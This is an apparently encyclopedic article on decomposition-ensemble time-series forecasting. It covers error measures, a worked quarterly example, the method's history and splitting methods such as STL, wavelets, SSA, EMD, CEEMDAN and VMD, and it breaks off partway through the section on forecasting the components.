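# Decomposition-ensemble forecasting: splitting a series, forecasting the parts and adding them up

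## The three steps and where the method came from

Decomposition-ensemble forecasting predicts a time series in three steps: split the series into simpler ones, forecast each of them, and combine the results into a forecast of the original. Researchers apply it mostly to series that fluctuate a lot, such as electricity demand, wind speed, oil prices and exchange rates. They often report that it greatly reduces the error of an ordinary model. Critics object that many of these gains come from a flaw in how researchers tested the method.

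### Forecasts and their errors

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly load on a power grid. Every forecast has an origin, the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, and a horizon, the number of time steps from the origin to the moment being forecast. If a grid operator uses hourly data up to noon to forecast the load at three o'clock, the origin is noon and the horizon is three steps.

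Researchers test a forecasting method by fitting a model to only the earlier part of a series, the training period, and comparing its forecasts with the actual values in the later part, the test period. In *Multiscale Combined Model Based on Run-Length-Judgment Method*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2014) used 335 monthly prices of West Texas Intermediate crude oil. They trained on January 1986 to December 2011 and tested on the remaining 23 months.

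Three measures of error recur in this literature. With $x_t$ for the actual value, $\hat{x}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts in the test, they are the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error and the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|x_t-\hat{x}_t| \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(x_t-\hat{x}_t)^2} \qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t}\left|\frac{x_t-\hat{x}_t}{x_t}\right|$$

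Lower is better for MAE, RMSE and MAPE. MAE and RMSE are in the units of the series, and because RMSE squares each error, a few large errors weigh heavily in it. MAPE has no units, but it becomes very large when actual values are close to zero.

These numbers mean little unless they are compared with those of another forecast for the same test period. *Hybrid Forecasting Methods* (2023), a systematic review of models that pair a statistical method with a neural network, lists MAPE values for these models ranging from 0.072 for housing sales in Turkey to 34,323 for water levels in an Indian reservoir. Some of the underlying papers evidently give a fraction where others give a percentage. The simplest forecast to compare against is the no-change forecast, also called the persistence or random-walk forecast, which uses the latest known value for every horizon.

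### The method in symbols

The first step writes the series as a sum of $K$ components:

$$x_t = c_{1,t} + c_{2,t} + \dots + c_{K,t}$$

In the second step, a model forecasts each component separately. Write $\hat{c}_{k,T+h|T}$ for the forecast of component $k$ at time $T+h$, given data up to the origin $T$. The third step adds the forecasts up:

$$\hat{x}_{T+h|T} = \hat{c}_{1,T+h|T} + \hat{c}_{2,T+h|T} + \dots + \hat{c}_{K,T+h|T}$$

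Researchers also call the components modes, sub-signals or intrinsic mode functions (IMFs). The last name comes from empirical mode decomposition (EMD), a popular technique that removes oscillations from a series, fastest first, until only a slow drift remains. *A Review on Hybrid Empirical Mode Decomposition Models for Wind Speed* (Bokde, Feijóo and colleagues, 2019) describes simply adding the component forecasts, including one for the drift, as the usual last step in wind forecasting.

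A forecaster can also give each component forecast a weight $w_k$ and use $\sum_k w_k\,\hat{c}_{k,T+h|T}$, or replace the sum with a model that learns how to combine the forecasts. In their oil study, Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, to predict the actual price from four component forecasts. Some methods split the series into components that are multiplied together. Mbuli, Mathonsi and colleagues (2020) reviewed work on power systems in *Decomposition forecasting methods* and found that most papers multiplied the components, so that a seasonal effect might raise demand by 10% rather than by a fixed amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

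### A worked example

Suppose a factory used 109, 101, 98, 112, 115, 111, 104 and 122 megawatt-hours of electricity in eight consecutive quarters. The forecast origin is the end of the eighth quarter, and the task is to forecast the next four quarters.

Average use was 105 in the first year and 113 in the second, so the trend rises by 8 over four quarters, or 2 a quarter. The straight line through those two averages has the value $100 + 2t$ in quarter $t$. Subtracting it from the data leaves 7, −3, −8 and 4 in the first year and 5, −1, −10 and 6 in the second. Averaging the two values for each quarter of the year gives the repeating pattern of 6, −2, −9 and 5, and whatever is left over is noise.

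| Quarter | Use | Trend | Pattern | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 102 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 101 | 104 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 98 | 106 | −9 | 1 |
| 4 | 112 | 108 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 115 | 110 | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | 111 | 112 | −2 | 1 |
| 7 | 104 | 114 | −9 | −1 |
| 8 | 122 | 116 | 5 | 1 |

Each component now gets its own forecast. The trend continues along its line to 118, 120, 122 and 124, and the pattern repeats. The noise averages zero, and eight values are too few to show much else about it, so its forecast is zero. Adding the three forecasts gives 124, 118, 113 and 129.

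If actual use turns out to be 126, 117, 112 and 131, the forecasts miss by 2, 1, 1 and 2, for an MAE of 1.5, an RMSE of 1.58 and a MAPE of 1.2%. The no-change forecast, 122 for all four quarters, would miss by 4, 5, 10 and 9, for an MAE of 7. A paper could truthfully report that decomposition cut the MAE by 79%.

But a rule that splits nothing has the same MAE of 1.5. It adds the past year's growth of 8 to the figure for the same quarter a year earlier, which gives forecasts of 123, 119, 112 and 130. Its RMSE is slightly worse, at 1.87. So the 79% measures the value of knowing the trend and the season, and a forecaster can use that knowledge with or without a split. To show that the split itself helps, one must compare it with a method that uses the same knowledge but leaves the series whole.

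### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Elsewhere in forecasting, an ensemble is a set of different forecasts of the same quantity. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to Francis Galton, who noticed at a competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the actual weight. Bates and Granger made the idea popular among forecasters in 1969. The combined forecast is usually a weighted average, and equal weights are surprisingly hard to beat. The review deliberately leaves out methods that generate several series from one, forecast each and combine the results, treating them as a separate kind of combination.

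Decomposition-ensemble belongs to the kind that the review leaves out. It is like having one person guess the weight of the ox's head, another the weight of its legs and a third the rest, then adding up the three guesses. For the ninth quarter in the example above, the component forecasts were 118, 6 and 0, and their average, 41, is not a forecast of the series or of any component. Bokde and colleagues make the same distinction between "competitive" hybrids, in which several models forecast the whole series and the forecaster averages the results, and "cooperative" ones, in which each model does part of the job and the forecaster sums the parts.

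If $K$ rival forecasts have independent errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, their average has an error variance of $\sigma^2/K$, so each extra forecast reduces it. Decomposition-ensemble forecasting adds its component forecasts instead, and with the same kind of errors the sum has an error variance of $K\sigma^2$. It therefore gets none of the error reduction from averaging that made Galton's crowd accurate. The method can only improve on a direct forecast of the whole series if the components are so much easier to forecast that their combined error is smaller.

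### From seasonal adjustment to TEI@I

Splitting a series is much older than the phrase "decomposition and ensemble". Government statisticians routinely remove the seasonal pattern from figures such as unemployment to show the underlying movement, and the hand-worked split above is a crude version of that seasonal adjustment. *Telescope* (2023), a paper on an automated forecasting system, lists several ways forecasters have used the same idea. Taylor and Letham at Facebook split a series into trend, season and holiday effects. Smyl at Uber removed the season with exponential smoothing, which weights recent observations most heavily, and extrapolated with a neural network. Bergmeir and colleagues used both kinds of ensemble at once. They separated out the irregular part of a series, reshuffled it to make many artificial versions of the series, forecast every version and took the median.

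Seasonal adjustment needs a pattern that repeats on a known calendar, and oil prices show little such pattern. Wavelet transforms don't need one. They split a series into bands of slower and faster movement. Wang, Hu and colleagues recount that, in oil forecasting, Nguyen and Nabney combined a wavelet split with machine learning and a model of changing volatility, while de Souza e Silva and colleagues used wavelets with hidden Markov models to predict the direction of the price.

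The group around Shouyang Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which made "decomposition and ensemble" a principle, started from a broader approach called the TEI@I methodology. The letters stand for text mining, econometrics, intelligence (meaning artificial intelligence) and their integration. *TEI@I Methodology for Economic Forecasting* (Wang, 2025) dates the methodology to 2002. Wang, Lean Yu and Kin Keung Lai applied it to crude oil in a 2005 paper.

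Tian, Liu and colleagues (2013) later applied the method to container traffic at Hong Kong's port in *Analysis and forecasting of port logistics using TEI@I methodology*. They forecast the linear part of the series with econometric models and the nonlinear part with a neural network. They then used event studies and an expert system to estimate how economic and other events would affect demand, and combined the three results. Yu, Wang and Lai (2008) built a similar hybrid in *Forecasting China's Foreign Trade Volume*, using text mining and expert judgment to estimate the effect of irregular events.

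TEI@I therefore divides a forecasting problem by type of explanation, and one part uses information from outside the series, taken from news and experts. The decomposition-ensemble method still divides the problem, but it uses a signal-processing technique to split the series into components that fluctuate at different speeds, and its models receive only past values of the series. *Forecasting crude oil price with an EMD-based neural network ensemble learning paradigm* (2008), by the same three authors, applied this approach to oil prices, using EMD and one neural network per component.

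Tang, Yu and colleagues (2012) state the principle most clearly, in *A novel hybrid ensemble learning paradigm for nuclear energy consumption forecasting*. They describe China's nuclear energy consumption as volatile, complex and irregular, and forecasting it whole as "a difficult task". Splitting the series turns this into "some relatively easy subtasks", one for each component, a strategy others call "divide and conquer". A regression model forecasts each component, and a second model of the same type combines the forecasts.

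Researchers usually argue that the subtasks are easier because the components are closer to stationary, which means that their average level and the size of their swings change less over time. Qian, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *A review and discussion of decomposition-based hybrid models for wind energy forecasting*, make this part of their definition of the whole family of methods. The wind studies in the review by Bokde and colleagues also claim that EMD removes noise and large fluctuations. But the components add up to the original series, so the noise has moved into one of them, and someone must still forecast it or ignore it. Some authors ignore it by discarding the fastest component, while others insist that this component holds useful information.

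### The spread through energy forecasting

In 2014, Wang, Hu and colleagues described such models as being at an early stage of development. Mbuli and colleagues found that the yearly number of papers on decomposition in power systems rose substantially after that year, and they attribute the rise to studies forecasting the output of distributed generation (small power sources spread across the grid). In the wind papers that Bokde and colleagues collected, more than 80% of the models forecast at steps of ten minutes to an hour. Researchers in China contributed most of them, followed by those in the United States.

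Counts for the wider field are rough, partly because "ensemble" has two meanings. In their review of forecast combinations, Wang and colleagues found that papers on combining made up 13.8% of all forecasting papers in the Web of Science database in 2021. Their search included every paper with "forecast" within five words of "ensemble", so it must have counted decomposition-ensemble papers too, although the review does not cover the method. *Hybrid Forecasting Methods* started from 1,435 search results for 2019 to 2022 and kept 21 studies, a few of which split the series with wavelets first. In all 21, the hybrid beat the single models that went into it. This is weak evidence for hybrids, because researchers have little reason to publish one that does worse than its parts.

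Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), including Shouyang Wang from the founding group, compared decomposition methods for crude oil prices in *原油价格预测中模态分解方法的比较研究*. They still report that decomposition significantly improves forecasts, and they sort the methods into three tiers by performance. Other tests have had the opposite result. *On practical challenges of decomposition-based hybrid forecasting algorithms for wind speed* (2016) found that, in practical wind and solar cases, existing EMD-based methods could do worse than a model that doesn't split the series.

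One likely reason for the conflict is when researchers split the series. According to *Deep learning models for price forecasting of financial time series* (2023), a review, most models of this type split the series only once, which puts future information into the training data. In the factory example, the trend and pattern came from the first eight quarters alone. Fitting the line and the quarterly averages to all twelve quarters, including the four test quarters, lowers the MAE from 1.5 to 1.0, but nobody could have made those forecasts at the end of the eighth quarter.

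## Step one: ways of splitting a series

Every splitting method turns a series into components as long as the original. Moving averages and wavelets apply the same arithmetic to every series, while empirical mode decomposition and variational mode decomposition take the shape or frequency of the components from the data. The second approach suits irregular series such as oil prices, but makes the result depend more on the user's settings.

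### Moving averages and STL

The simplest split estimates the trend with a moving average. For quarterly data the average has to span a whole year, so that the high and low seasons cancel out:

$$\text{trend}_t=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-2}+x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}+\tfrac{1}{2}x_{t+2}\right)$$

For the factory in the worked example, this gives 105.75, 107.75, 109.75 and 111.75 in quarters 3 to 6, very close to the straight line used there. The seasonal pattern and the remainder then follow in the same way as before.

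The formula needs two values on each side, so it gives no trend for quarters 7 and 8, which matter most to someone forecasting quarter 9. An average of the latest four quarters avoids this problem but lags the line. At the end of quarter 8, the average is 113, while the line is at 116.

STL, short for seasonal-trend decomposition using LOESS, is a more refined method that Cleveland and colleagues introduced in 1990. LOESS is a smoother that fits a line or parabola around each point, giving nearby values the most weight. The user supplies the length of the season, such as 12 for monthly data. In each pass of its main loop, STL subtracts its current trend estimate from the data, then smooths the January values as their own series, the February values as another, and so on. It removes any slow drift from the result to get the seasonal component, then subtracts that component from the data and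 smooths what is left to get a better trend estimate. An optional outer loop gives outliers less weight. The remainder is the data minus the trend and seasonal components, so the three components always add up exactly to the original series.

STL lets the January effect change gradually over the years, which the hand-worked split did not. But it looks for only one seasonal cycle, and the user has to set its length. In *Cloud Performance Decomposition for Long-Term Performance Engineering*, Debnath, Hart and colleagues (2026) applied STL to 301 days of response times from a cloud service. It returned a two-week cycle but missed the monthly and quarterly ones, and a statistical test showed that the remainder was not random.

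They then split the series by hand, removing a straight-line trend, a sine wave with a period of 180 days, two more with periods of about 56 and 15 days, and finally the weekly patterns. The 180-day wave is doubtful, because 301 days cover fewer than two of its cycles. Even so, when they split only the first 301 days for each of 11 services and forecast the next 28, the average MAPE was 1.8%, better than with STL. The test used only past data, but it had a single forecast origin.

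### The discrete wavelet transform

A discrete wavelet transform repeatedly separates a series into a smoother version and the detail that the smoothing removed. The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, replaces each pair of values with their average. The factory's eight quarters form the pairs (109, 101), (98, 112), (115, 111) and (104, 122), with averages of 105, 105, 113 and 113. Averaging those in pairs gives 105 and 113, and averaging once more gives 109. The detail at each level is the difference between the values before and after averaging:

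| Quarter | Use | Level 1 detail | Level 2 detail | Level 3 detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 109 |
| 2 | 101 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 109 |
| 3 | 98 | −7 | 0 | −4 | 109 |
| 4 | 112 | 7 | 0 | −4 | 109 |
| 5 | 115 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| 6 | 111 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| 7 | 104 | −9 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| 8 | 122 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 109 |

The components in each row add up exactly to the original value. The level 1 detail holds the fastest movements, and each further level holds movements about half as fast as the one before. The steady trend has turned into a step from 105 to 113 because the Haar wavelet can only produce flat blocks. Longer wavelets take weighted averages over more values and give smoother components, but they need more data beyond each end of the series.

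The zeros at level 2 are misleading because the trend and the seasonal pattern cancel there. In each year the trend contributes −2, −2, 2 and 2, and the seasonal pattern contributes 2, 2, −2 and −2. Wavelets separate fast movements from slow ones, but a single cause can produce both.

The result also depends on where the pairs begin. Suppose the ninth quarter's value is 126 and the forecaster splits the latest eight values again. Quarter 8 now forms a pair with quarter 9 instead of quarter 7, and its level 1 detail changes from 9 to −2, although the factory's use in quarter 8 is still 122. A model trained on the old components would receive a very different input for the same quarter.

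### Singular spectrum analysis

Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) finds patterns that recur in short stretches of the series. *Variations of singular spectrum analysis for separability improvement* (2013) sets out the basic algorithm in four steps.

The first step, embedding, cuts the series into overlapping windows of length $L$ and makes each one a column of a matrix. With $L=4$, the factory data become

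$$\mathbf{X}=\begin{pmatrix}109&101&98&112&115\\101&98&112&115&111\\98&112&115&111&104\\112&115&111&104&122\end{pmatrix}$$

The second step is a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. It writes $\mathbf{X}$ as a sum of simple matrices,

$$\mathbf{X}=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,U_iV_i^{\mathsf T}$$

where the column $U_i$ is a pattern of length $L$, the row $V_i^{\mathsf T}$ gives its strength in each window, and $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, the singular value, gives its overall size. The largest pattern usually reflects the level of the series.

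In the third step, grouping, the user adds the matrices that seem to belong to the same movement. A regular cycle usually takes two matrices, just as a wave with an arbitrary starting point is the sum of a sine and a cosine. The last step turns each group back into a series. In $\mathbf{X}$, quarter 4's value, 112, appears four times along a diagonal running from lower left to upper right. In a grouped matrix, the entries in those four positions generally differ, so the algorithm averages them. Averaging preserves sums, so the components add up exactly to the original series if the user keeps every group.

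The user has to choose the window length $L$ and how to group the components. *Two-stage Variational Mode Decomposition and Support Vector Regression for Streamflow Forecasting*, by Zuo, Luo and colleagues, used a 12-month window for monthly river flow to match the yearly cycle, and kept all 12 components separate because grouping might hide information.

SSA separates two movements well only if their patterns differ enough in shape and size. According to *On the choice of parameters in Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2010), recovering a signal from noise requires, roughly, that the signal's smallest singular value exceed the noise's largest. A weak cycle in a noisy series therefore mixes with the noise. *Multivariate and 2D Extensions of Singular Spectrum Analysis with the Rssa Package* (2013) recommends checking a grouping by testing whether the components' matrices are orthogonal to each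 other (roughly, uncorrelated).

### Empirical mode decomposition

Norden Huang and colleagues introduced EMD in 1998 for data whose cycles change in size and speed. Its components, called intrinsic mode functions, must meet two conditions. The total number of peaks and troughs must be within one of the number of times the component crosses zero. The average of the upper and lower envelopes (the curves through the peaks and through the troughs) must be zero everywhere. A component that meets both conditions oscillates around zero, with a height and speed that may vary.

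Huang and Wu (2008), in *A review on Hilbert-Huang transform*, describe the algorithm, which they call sifting:

1. Find every local maximum and minimum of the series.
2. Draw a smooth curve, usually a cubic spline, through the maxima and another through the minima.
3. Subtract the average of the two curves from the series.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the result until it meets the two conditions. This is the first component, $c_1$.
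5. Subtract $c_1$ from the series and start again with what is left. Stop when the rest has at most one turning point.

The final rest, $r_n$, is the slow drift. Since the algorithm gets each new series by subtraction, the sum is exact:

$$x_t=\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_{j,t}+r_{n,t}$$

The user doesn't choose the number of components, but does have to decide when to stop sifting. The original rule is to stop when one more round changes the result by less than a set amount. Huang and Wu admit that nobody knows what that amount should be, and that the result may still violate the two conditions. A later rule is to stop once the numbers of extrema and zero crossings agree to within one and stay the same for $S$ rounds in a row. Tests suggested setting $S$ between 3 and 8. Too much sifting removes all variation in the component's amplitude. *Equivalent Effect Function and Fast Intrinsic Mode Decomposition*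 (2011) objects that different stopping values give different components, that choosing one is subjective, and that the splines can overshoot the data.

EMD is also less reliable at the ends of the series. The factory data have just three clear turning points, 98, 115 and 104. Whether the last value, 122, is a peak depends on the next quarter, so the upper curve is poorly constrained there. *Introducing libeemd* (Luukko, Helske and Räsänen, 2017), a paper on a free program for EMD, describes a common remedy. The program extends a straight line through the last two peaks to place an artificial peak at the end of the series, or uses the last data point if that is higher. It does the same for the troughs, with the directions reversed. This reduces the errors at the ends, which otherwise spread inward with each round of sifting.

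No theory establishes how accurate EMD is in general. *Synchrosqueezed Wavelet Transforms* (2009) describes several parts of EMD as ad hoc, notes that noise can make its results unstable, and proposes an alternative with firmer mathematical foundations.

### Mode mixing, EEMD and CEEMDAN

The best-known failure of EMD is mode mixing. *Serial-EMD* (2021) defines it as one component containing movements of very different speeds, or several components containing movements of similar speed. It usually happens when a fast movement comes and goes. For example, a power series may have a daily cycle and occasional bursts of rapid flicker. During a burst, nearly all the peaks come from the flicker, so the flicker goes into the first component and the daily cycle into the second. Between bursts, the daily cycle is the fastest movement, so it goes into the first component. A model of that component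 has to forecast a series that switches between flicker and a daily cycle without warning.

Ensemble EMD (EEMD) deals with this by adding noise. It makes $M$ copies of the series, adds different random noise $w^{(m)}$ to each, splits every copy with EMD, and averages the first components, the second components and so on:

$$\bar c_{k,t}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_{k,t}^{(m)}$$

Because the noise always contains fast movement, the first component no longer picks up the daily cycle between bursts. *Theory of the Hilbert Spectrum* (2015) explains that the noise has to be strong enough to do this, and that averaging then removes most of it. The "ensemble" here is the set of noisy copies, a third use of the word.

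Luukko and colleagues' program by default uses 250 copies and noise with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the series. The averaged components no longer add up exactly to the series. Each copy's components add up to the series plus that copy's noise, so the averaged components add up to the series plus the average noise. With the default settings, the average noise has a standard deviation $0.2/\sqrt{250}$ times that of the series, or about 1.3%. Halving it requires four times as many copies.

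CEEMDAN, or complete EEMD with adaptive noise, removes the leftover by averaging after each component rather than at the end. Its first component $\tilde c_1$ is the same as that of EEMD, and subtracting it leaves the remainder $r_1=x-\tilde c_1$. CEEMDAN then adds noise to each copy of $r_1$, using the first EMD component of the original noise, scaled to a suitable size, rather than the raw noise. It averages the first components of these noisy copies to get $\tilde c_2$. The next remainder is $r_2=r_1-\tilde c_2$, and so on. Since each remainder comes from subtraction, the parts again add up exactly to $x$, as in plain EMD.

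Luukko and colleagues applied CEEMDAN to the logarithm of British gas consumption and got five components and a trend. The first component held the seasonal effect. They combined the other four into one irregular component, which left much the same three parts that STL produces. CEEMDAN may therefore add little to STL for a series with one strong season.

### Variational mode decomposition

Dragomiretskiy and Zosso introduced variational mode decomposition (VMD) in 2014. EMD takes out one component after another, whereas VMD finds all $K$ of them together, and the user chooses $K$. It works on the spectrum of the series, written $\hat f(\omega)$, which gives the strength and timing of the wave at each frequency $\omega$. VMD divides this spectrum into the spectra $\hat u_k(\omega)$ of the components, each with its own centre frequency $\omega_k$. In the form given by Ohmichi (2026), in *Variational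 Mode Decomposition as Weighted Fuzzy c-Means*, it solves

$$\min_{\{\hat u_k\},\{\omega_k\}}\ \sum_{\omega}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\omega-\omega_k)^2\,|\hat u_k(\omega)|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k(\omega)=\hat f(\omega)\ \text{for every }\omega$$

The first expression adds up the power of every component at every frequency, multiplied by the squared distance between that frequency and the component's centre frequency. The total is small when each component occupies a narrow band of frequencies, which makes it a fairly regular wave. The constraint requires the components to add up to the series. Most papers give the same objective in terms of time instead of frequency. That version shifts each component so that its centre frequency becomes zero, then measures how fast the result still changes.

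The usual solver starts from a guess for each centre frequency and repeats three updates until little changes. Write $g_k$ for the part of the series that the other components leave unexplained, $p_k(\omega)$ for the share of component $k$'s power that lies at frequency $\omega$, and $e$ for the gap between the series and the sum of all the components. The updates are then

$$\hat u_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{g_k+\tfrac{1}{2}\hat\lambda}{1+2\alpha(\omega-\omega_k)^2}\qquad \omega_k^{\text{new}}=\sum_\omega\omega\,p_k(\omega)\qquad \hat\lambda^{\text{new}}=\hat\lambda+\tau e$$

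The first update takes $g_k$ and keeps mainly the frequencies near $\omega_k$, because the denominator grows with distance from $\omega_k$. The second moves the centre to the component's average frequency, weighted by power. In the third, $\hat\lambda$ accumulates the gap $e$, so the next round tends to reduce it. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of this correction, and many users switch it off by setting $\tau$ to zero.

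If $K$ is too small, different cycles end up in one component. If it is too large, VMD splits one cycle between two components or uses a component for noise. The penalty $\alpha$ is supposed to set the width of the bands. Zuo and colleagues give the usual warning that a small $\alpha$ lets noise into wide, overlapping components, while a large one makes them so narrow that information is lost.

Ohmichi's analysis shows that this advice holds only when $\tau$ is zero. With $\tau$ above zero, the solver, once it has settled, gives component $k$ the following share of the series at frequency $\omega$:

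$$s_k(\omega)=\frac{(\omega-\omega_k)^{-2}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}(\omega-\omega_\ell)^{-2}}$$

The formula doesn't contain $\alpha$, so the split is the same whatever value the user chose. If two components are centred on 0.1 and 0.3 cycles per time step, a wave at 0.15 is three times as far from the second centre as from the first, so 90% of it goes to the first component and 10% to the second. The components therefore overlap more than the phrase "narrow band" suggests.

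With $\tau$ at zero, the term $2\alpha$ joins the denominator, and the components leave out a share $2\alpha/(2\alpha+\sum_\ell(\omega-\omega_\ell)^{-2})$ of a wave at frequency $\omega$. If there is only one centre, the decomposition leaves out half of a wave whose frequency is $1/\sqrt{2\alpha}$ from the centre, and more of any wave farther away. A larger $\alpha$ shortens this distance, so more of the series is left out. Adding up the component forecasts therefore amounts to forecasting the missing part as zero. The value of $\alpha$ also depends on the unit of frequency, so a setting copied from another program may have a different effect.

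When $\tau$ is above zero, $\alpha$ can still affect how fast the solver settles or, because the problem can have several local solutions, which one it finds. Local solutions rarely mattered in Ohmichi's tests. He compared the usual solver with a faster one of his own in 800 pairs of runs, and both reached practically the same objective value in 798. In the other two, the usual solver stopped at a value more than twice as high. But all his test signals had three well-separated components plus noise, and he set VMD to find three. With oil prices, the number of components isn't known in advance, and they may not be well separated.

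### Empirical wavelets and second-round splitting

The empirical wavelet transform, which Jérôme Gilles introduced, also works on the spectrum, but without repeated updates. It first finds the frequency range of each component, then builds a filter for each range (Lucas and Gilles, 2024, *Multidimensional empirical wavelet transform*). The usual method is to locate the highest peaks of the spectrum and place the boundaries between them. The first filter keeps the slowest movements, and each of the others keeps one band of faster ones (*Empirical Fourier Decomposition*, 2019). The components add up exactly to the original series. An ordinary wavelet transform uses fixed bands, each half as fast as the last, while the empirical version fits its bands to the data. But if noise creates a false peak, a boundary ends up in the wrong place.

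Some forecasters split the fastest component a second time, because it is usually the most irregular and the hardest to forecast. They might split the series with CEEMDAN, split the first and fastest component again with VMD, and forecast the new pieces along with the other components. This adds a second set of settings, and any error in the first split carries over into the second.

### How the methods compare

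| Method | Do the components add up exactly? | What the user chooses | Cost of one split | Effect of one new observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred moving average | Yes, wherever there is a trend value | Window length | Very low | Earlier trend values stay the same |
| STL | Yes | Season length, amount of smoothing | Low | Mostly recent values change |
| Discrete wavelet transform | Yes | Wavelet, number of levels | Very low | Recent values change, or all of them if the pairs shift |
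| SSA | Yes, if all groups are kept | Window length, groups | Moderate | All values can change slightly, recent ones most |
| EMD | Yes | Stopping rule, treatment of the ends | Low | Recent values change, and sometimes the number of components |
| EEMD | No, some noise remains | As for EMD, plus noise level and number of copies | One EMD run per copy | As for EMD |
| CEEMDAN | Yes | As for EEMD | Similar to EEMD | As for EMD |
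| VMD | Only with $\tau$ above zero | $K$, $\alpha$, $\tau$, first guesses for the centres | Low | Mostly recent values change, but centres can move |
| Empirical wavelet transform | Yes | Number of bands, rule for the boundaries | Very low | All values change if a boundary moves |

Running time matters little for a single split. Ohmichi timed the usual VMD solver at 0.6 to 2 milliseconds for a signal of 1,000 values and three components, excluding the conversion to frequencies and back. For the EMD family, the choice of program can matter more than the choice of method. Luukko and colleagues found that another program took about 100 times as long as theirs to compute CEEMDAN. Running time adds up in a rolling-origin test that splits the data again at every origin. With 120 monthly origins and 250 noisy copies at each, EEMD needs 30,000 runs of EMD. This gives researchers a practical reason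 to split the whole series once, even though the split then uses data from after the forecast origin.

Zuo and colleagues tested how adding one observation changes a split. Using 792 months of flow measurements from a station on the Wei River in China, they ran VMD on the first 791 months, then on all 792, and compared the first component of each. The two agreed almost perfectly except near the end, where they differed widely. They report the same weakness for EEMD, SSA and the discrete wavelet transform. This matters because a forecasting model relies most on the latest values of each component, which are the ones that change. Later sections cover this boundary effect and wavelets that avoid it.

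Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *VMDNet* that splitting only short, recent windows often separates the components poorly, and that what each component represents changes between windows. The third component, for example, might be a daily cycle in one window and a half-day cycle in the next. Their forecasting model therefore receives each component's centre frequency along with its values.

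### Choosing the number of components

Most choices of $K$ rest on how the split looks. Zuo and colleagues started with two components and added one at a time until the frequencies of the last one overlapped with those of its neighbour, then went back one step, which gave eight components for the Wei River station. In *A novel decomposed-ensemble time series forecasting framework*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2023) ran EMD on German consumer prices, got ten components, and used ten for VMD as well. Their $K$ therefore depends on the stopping rule of EMD, which they had rejected for its flaws.

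Other researchers use a search program to pick the $K$ and $\alpha$ that score best on some measure of quality. Feng and colleagues list reconstruction error and sample entropy, a measure of irregularity, among the common choices. Reconstruction error is useless when the method forces the components to add up to the original series, because every $K$ then scores perfectly. Low irregularity can also mislead, because a narrow enough filter makes anything look regular. Even white noise, which nobody can forecast, splits into smooth waves. Luukko and colleagues warn that some EMD components may reflect only measurement noise, and point to a significance test that compares each component with what white noise would produce.

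The river study shows that a clean split can still lead to poor forecasts. Zuo and colleagues measured the correlations between the components from each method. They were below 0.001 for the wavelet transform and below 0.1 for VMD, while the SSA components overlapped heavily. From this they concluded that wavelets and VMD had great potential for forecasting and that SSA might do poorly. They then trained a support vector machine on each set of components to forecast the flow one, three, five and seven months ahead. They scored the forecasts by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. One month ahead, wavelets and SSA did about equally well. The benchmark was the one-month-ahead score of ARIMA, a standard statistical model. Seven months ahead, SSA still scored about twice the benchmark, while wavelets scored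 93% below it.

VMD performed best, but its lead may not be real. According to the paper, the authors added the test months one at a time, split the extended series, and took the last available pair of inputs and target from it. The split therefore seems to have included the month that the model had to forecast. This would explain why the VMD model was almost as accurate seven months ahead as one month ahead, with scores 132% and 139% above the ARIMA benchmark. If so, the ranking partly reflects how widely each method spreads one month's value over the months before it. The wavelets' failure is still informative, because such leakage would normally help a model.

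Feng and colleagues tried to choose the settings with forecasting in mind. For each $K$ from 2 to 15, they looked for the $\alpha$ that made the components share the least information. They then chose the $K$ with the lowest value of

$$(T-r)\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\sigma_k^2\Big)+\big(K(r+1)+1\big)\log(T-r)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the series, and $\hat\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the errors when a simple model predicts component $k$ from its previous $r=2$ values. The second term penalises a large $K$. Adding up the variances makes sense only if the errors in different components are uncorrelated, which VMD doesn't guarantee. The authors ran the search 20 times and kept the settings that forecast best in a validation period, which is data set aside for choosing settings.

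They tested this on Polish electricity demand two weeks ahead, splitting each input window separately so that no future data got in. Their model had a mean squared error of 0.231, against 0.240 when they chose $K$ and $\alpha$ by a common measure of regularity and 0.249 when they didn't split the series at all. So half of the gain from splitting depended on how they chose the settings. But the differences are small, and over five runs the first two figures had standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.009. Part of the improvement may also have come simply from comparing several candidates in the validation period, which needs no special formula.

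## Steps two and three: forecasting the components and combining them

After splitting a series, the forecaster has several component series to predict. The forecaster must decide which past values to give each model, which type of model suits each component, and how to combine the results into a single forecast.

### Choosing the inputs

Most models forecast a component from its own recent values, called lags. Lag 1 is the latest value, lag 2 is the one before it, and so on. Forecasters usually choose which lags to include by partial autocorrelation. At lag $k$, this is the correlation between a value and the value $k$ steps earlier, after removing the effect of the values in between. In a series of $n$ random values, about 95% of these correlations fall within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$, so forecasters keep the lags whose correlations fall outside that range. With 400 observations, the range is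 $\pm 0.098$.

Regular components need few lags. A wave of constant height and frequency $\omega$ (in radians per time step) follows the rule

$$c_t = 2\cos(\omega)\,c_{t-1} - c_{t-2}$$

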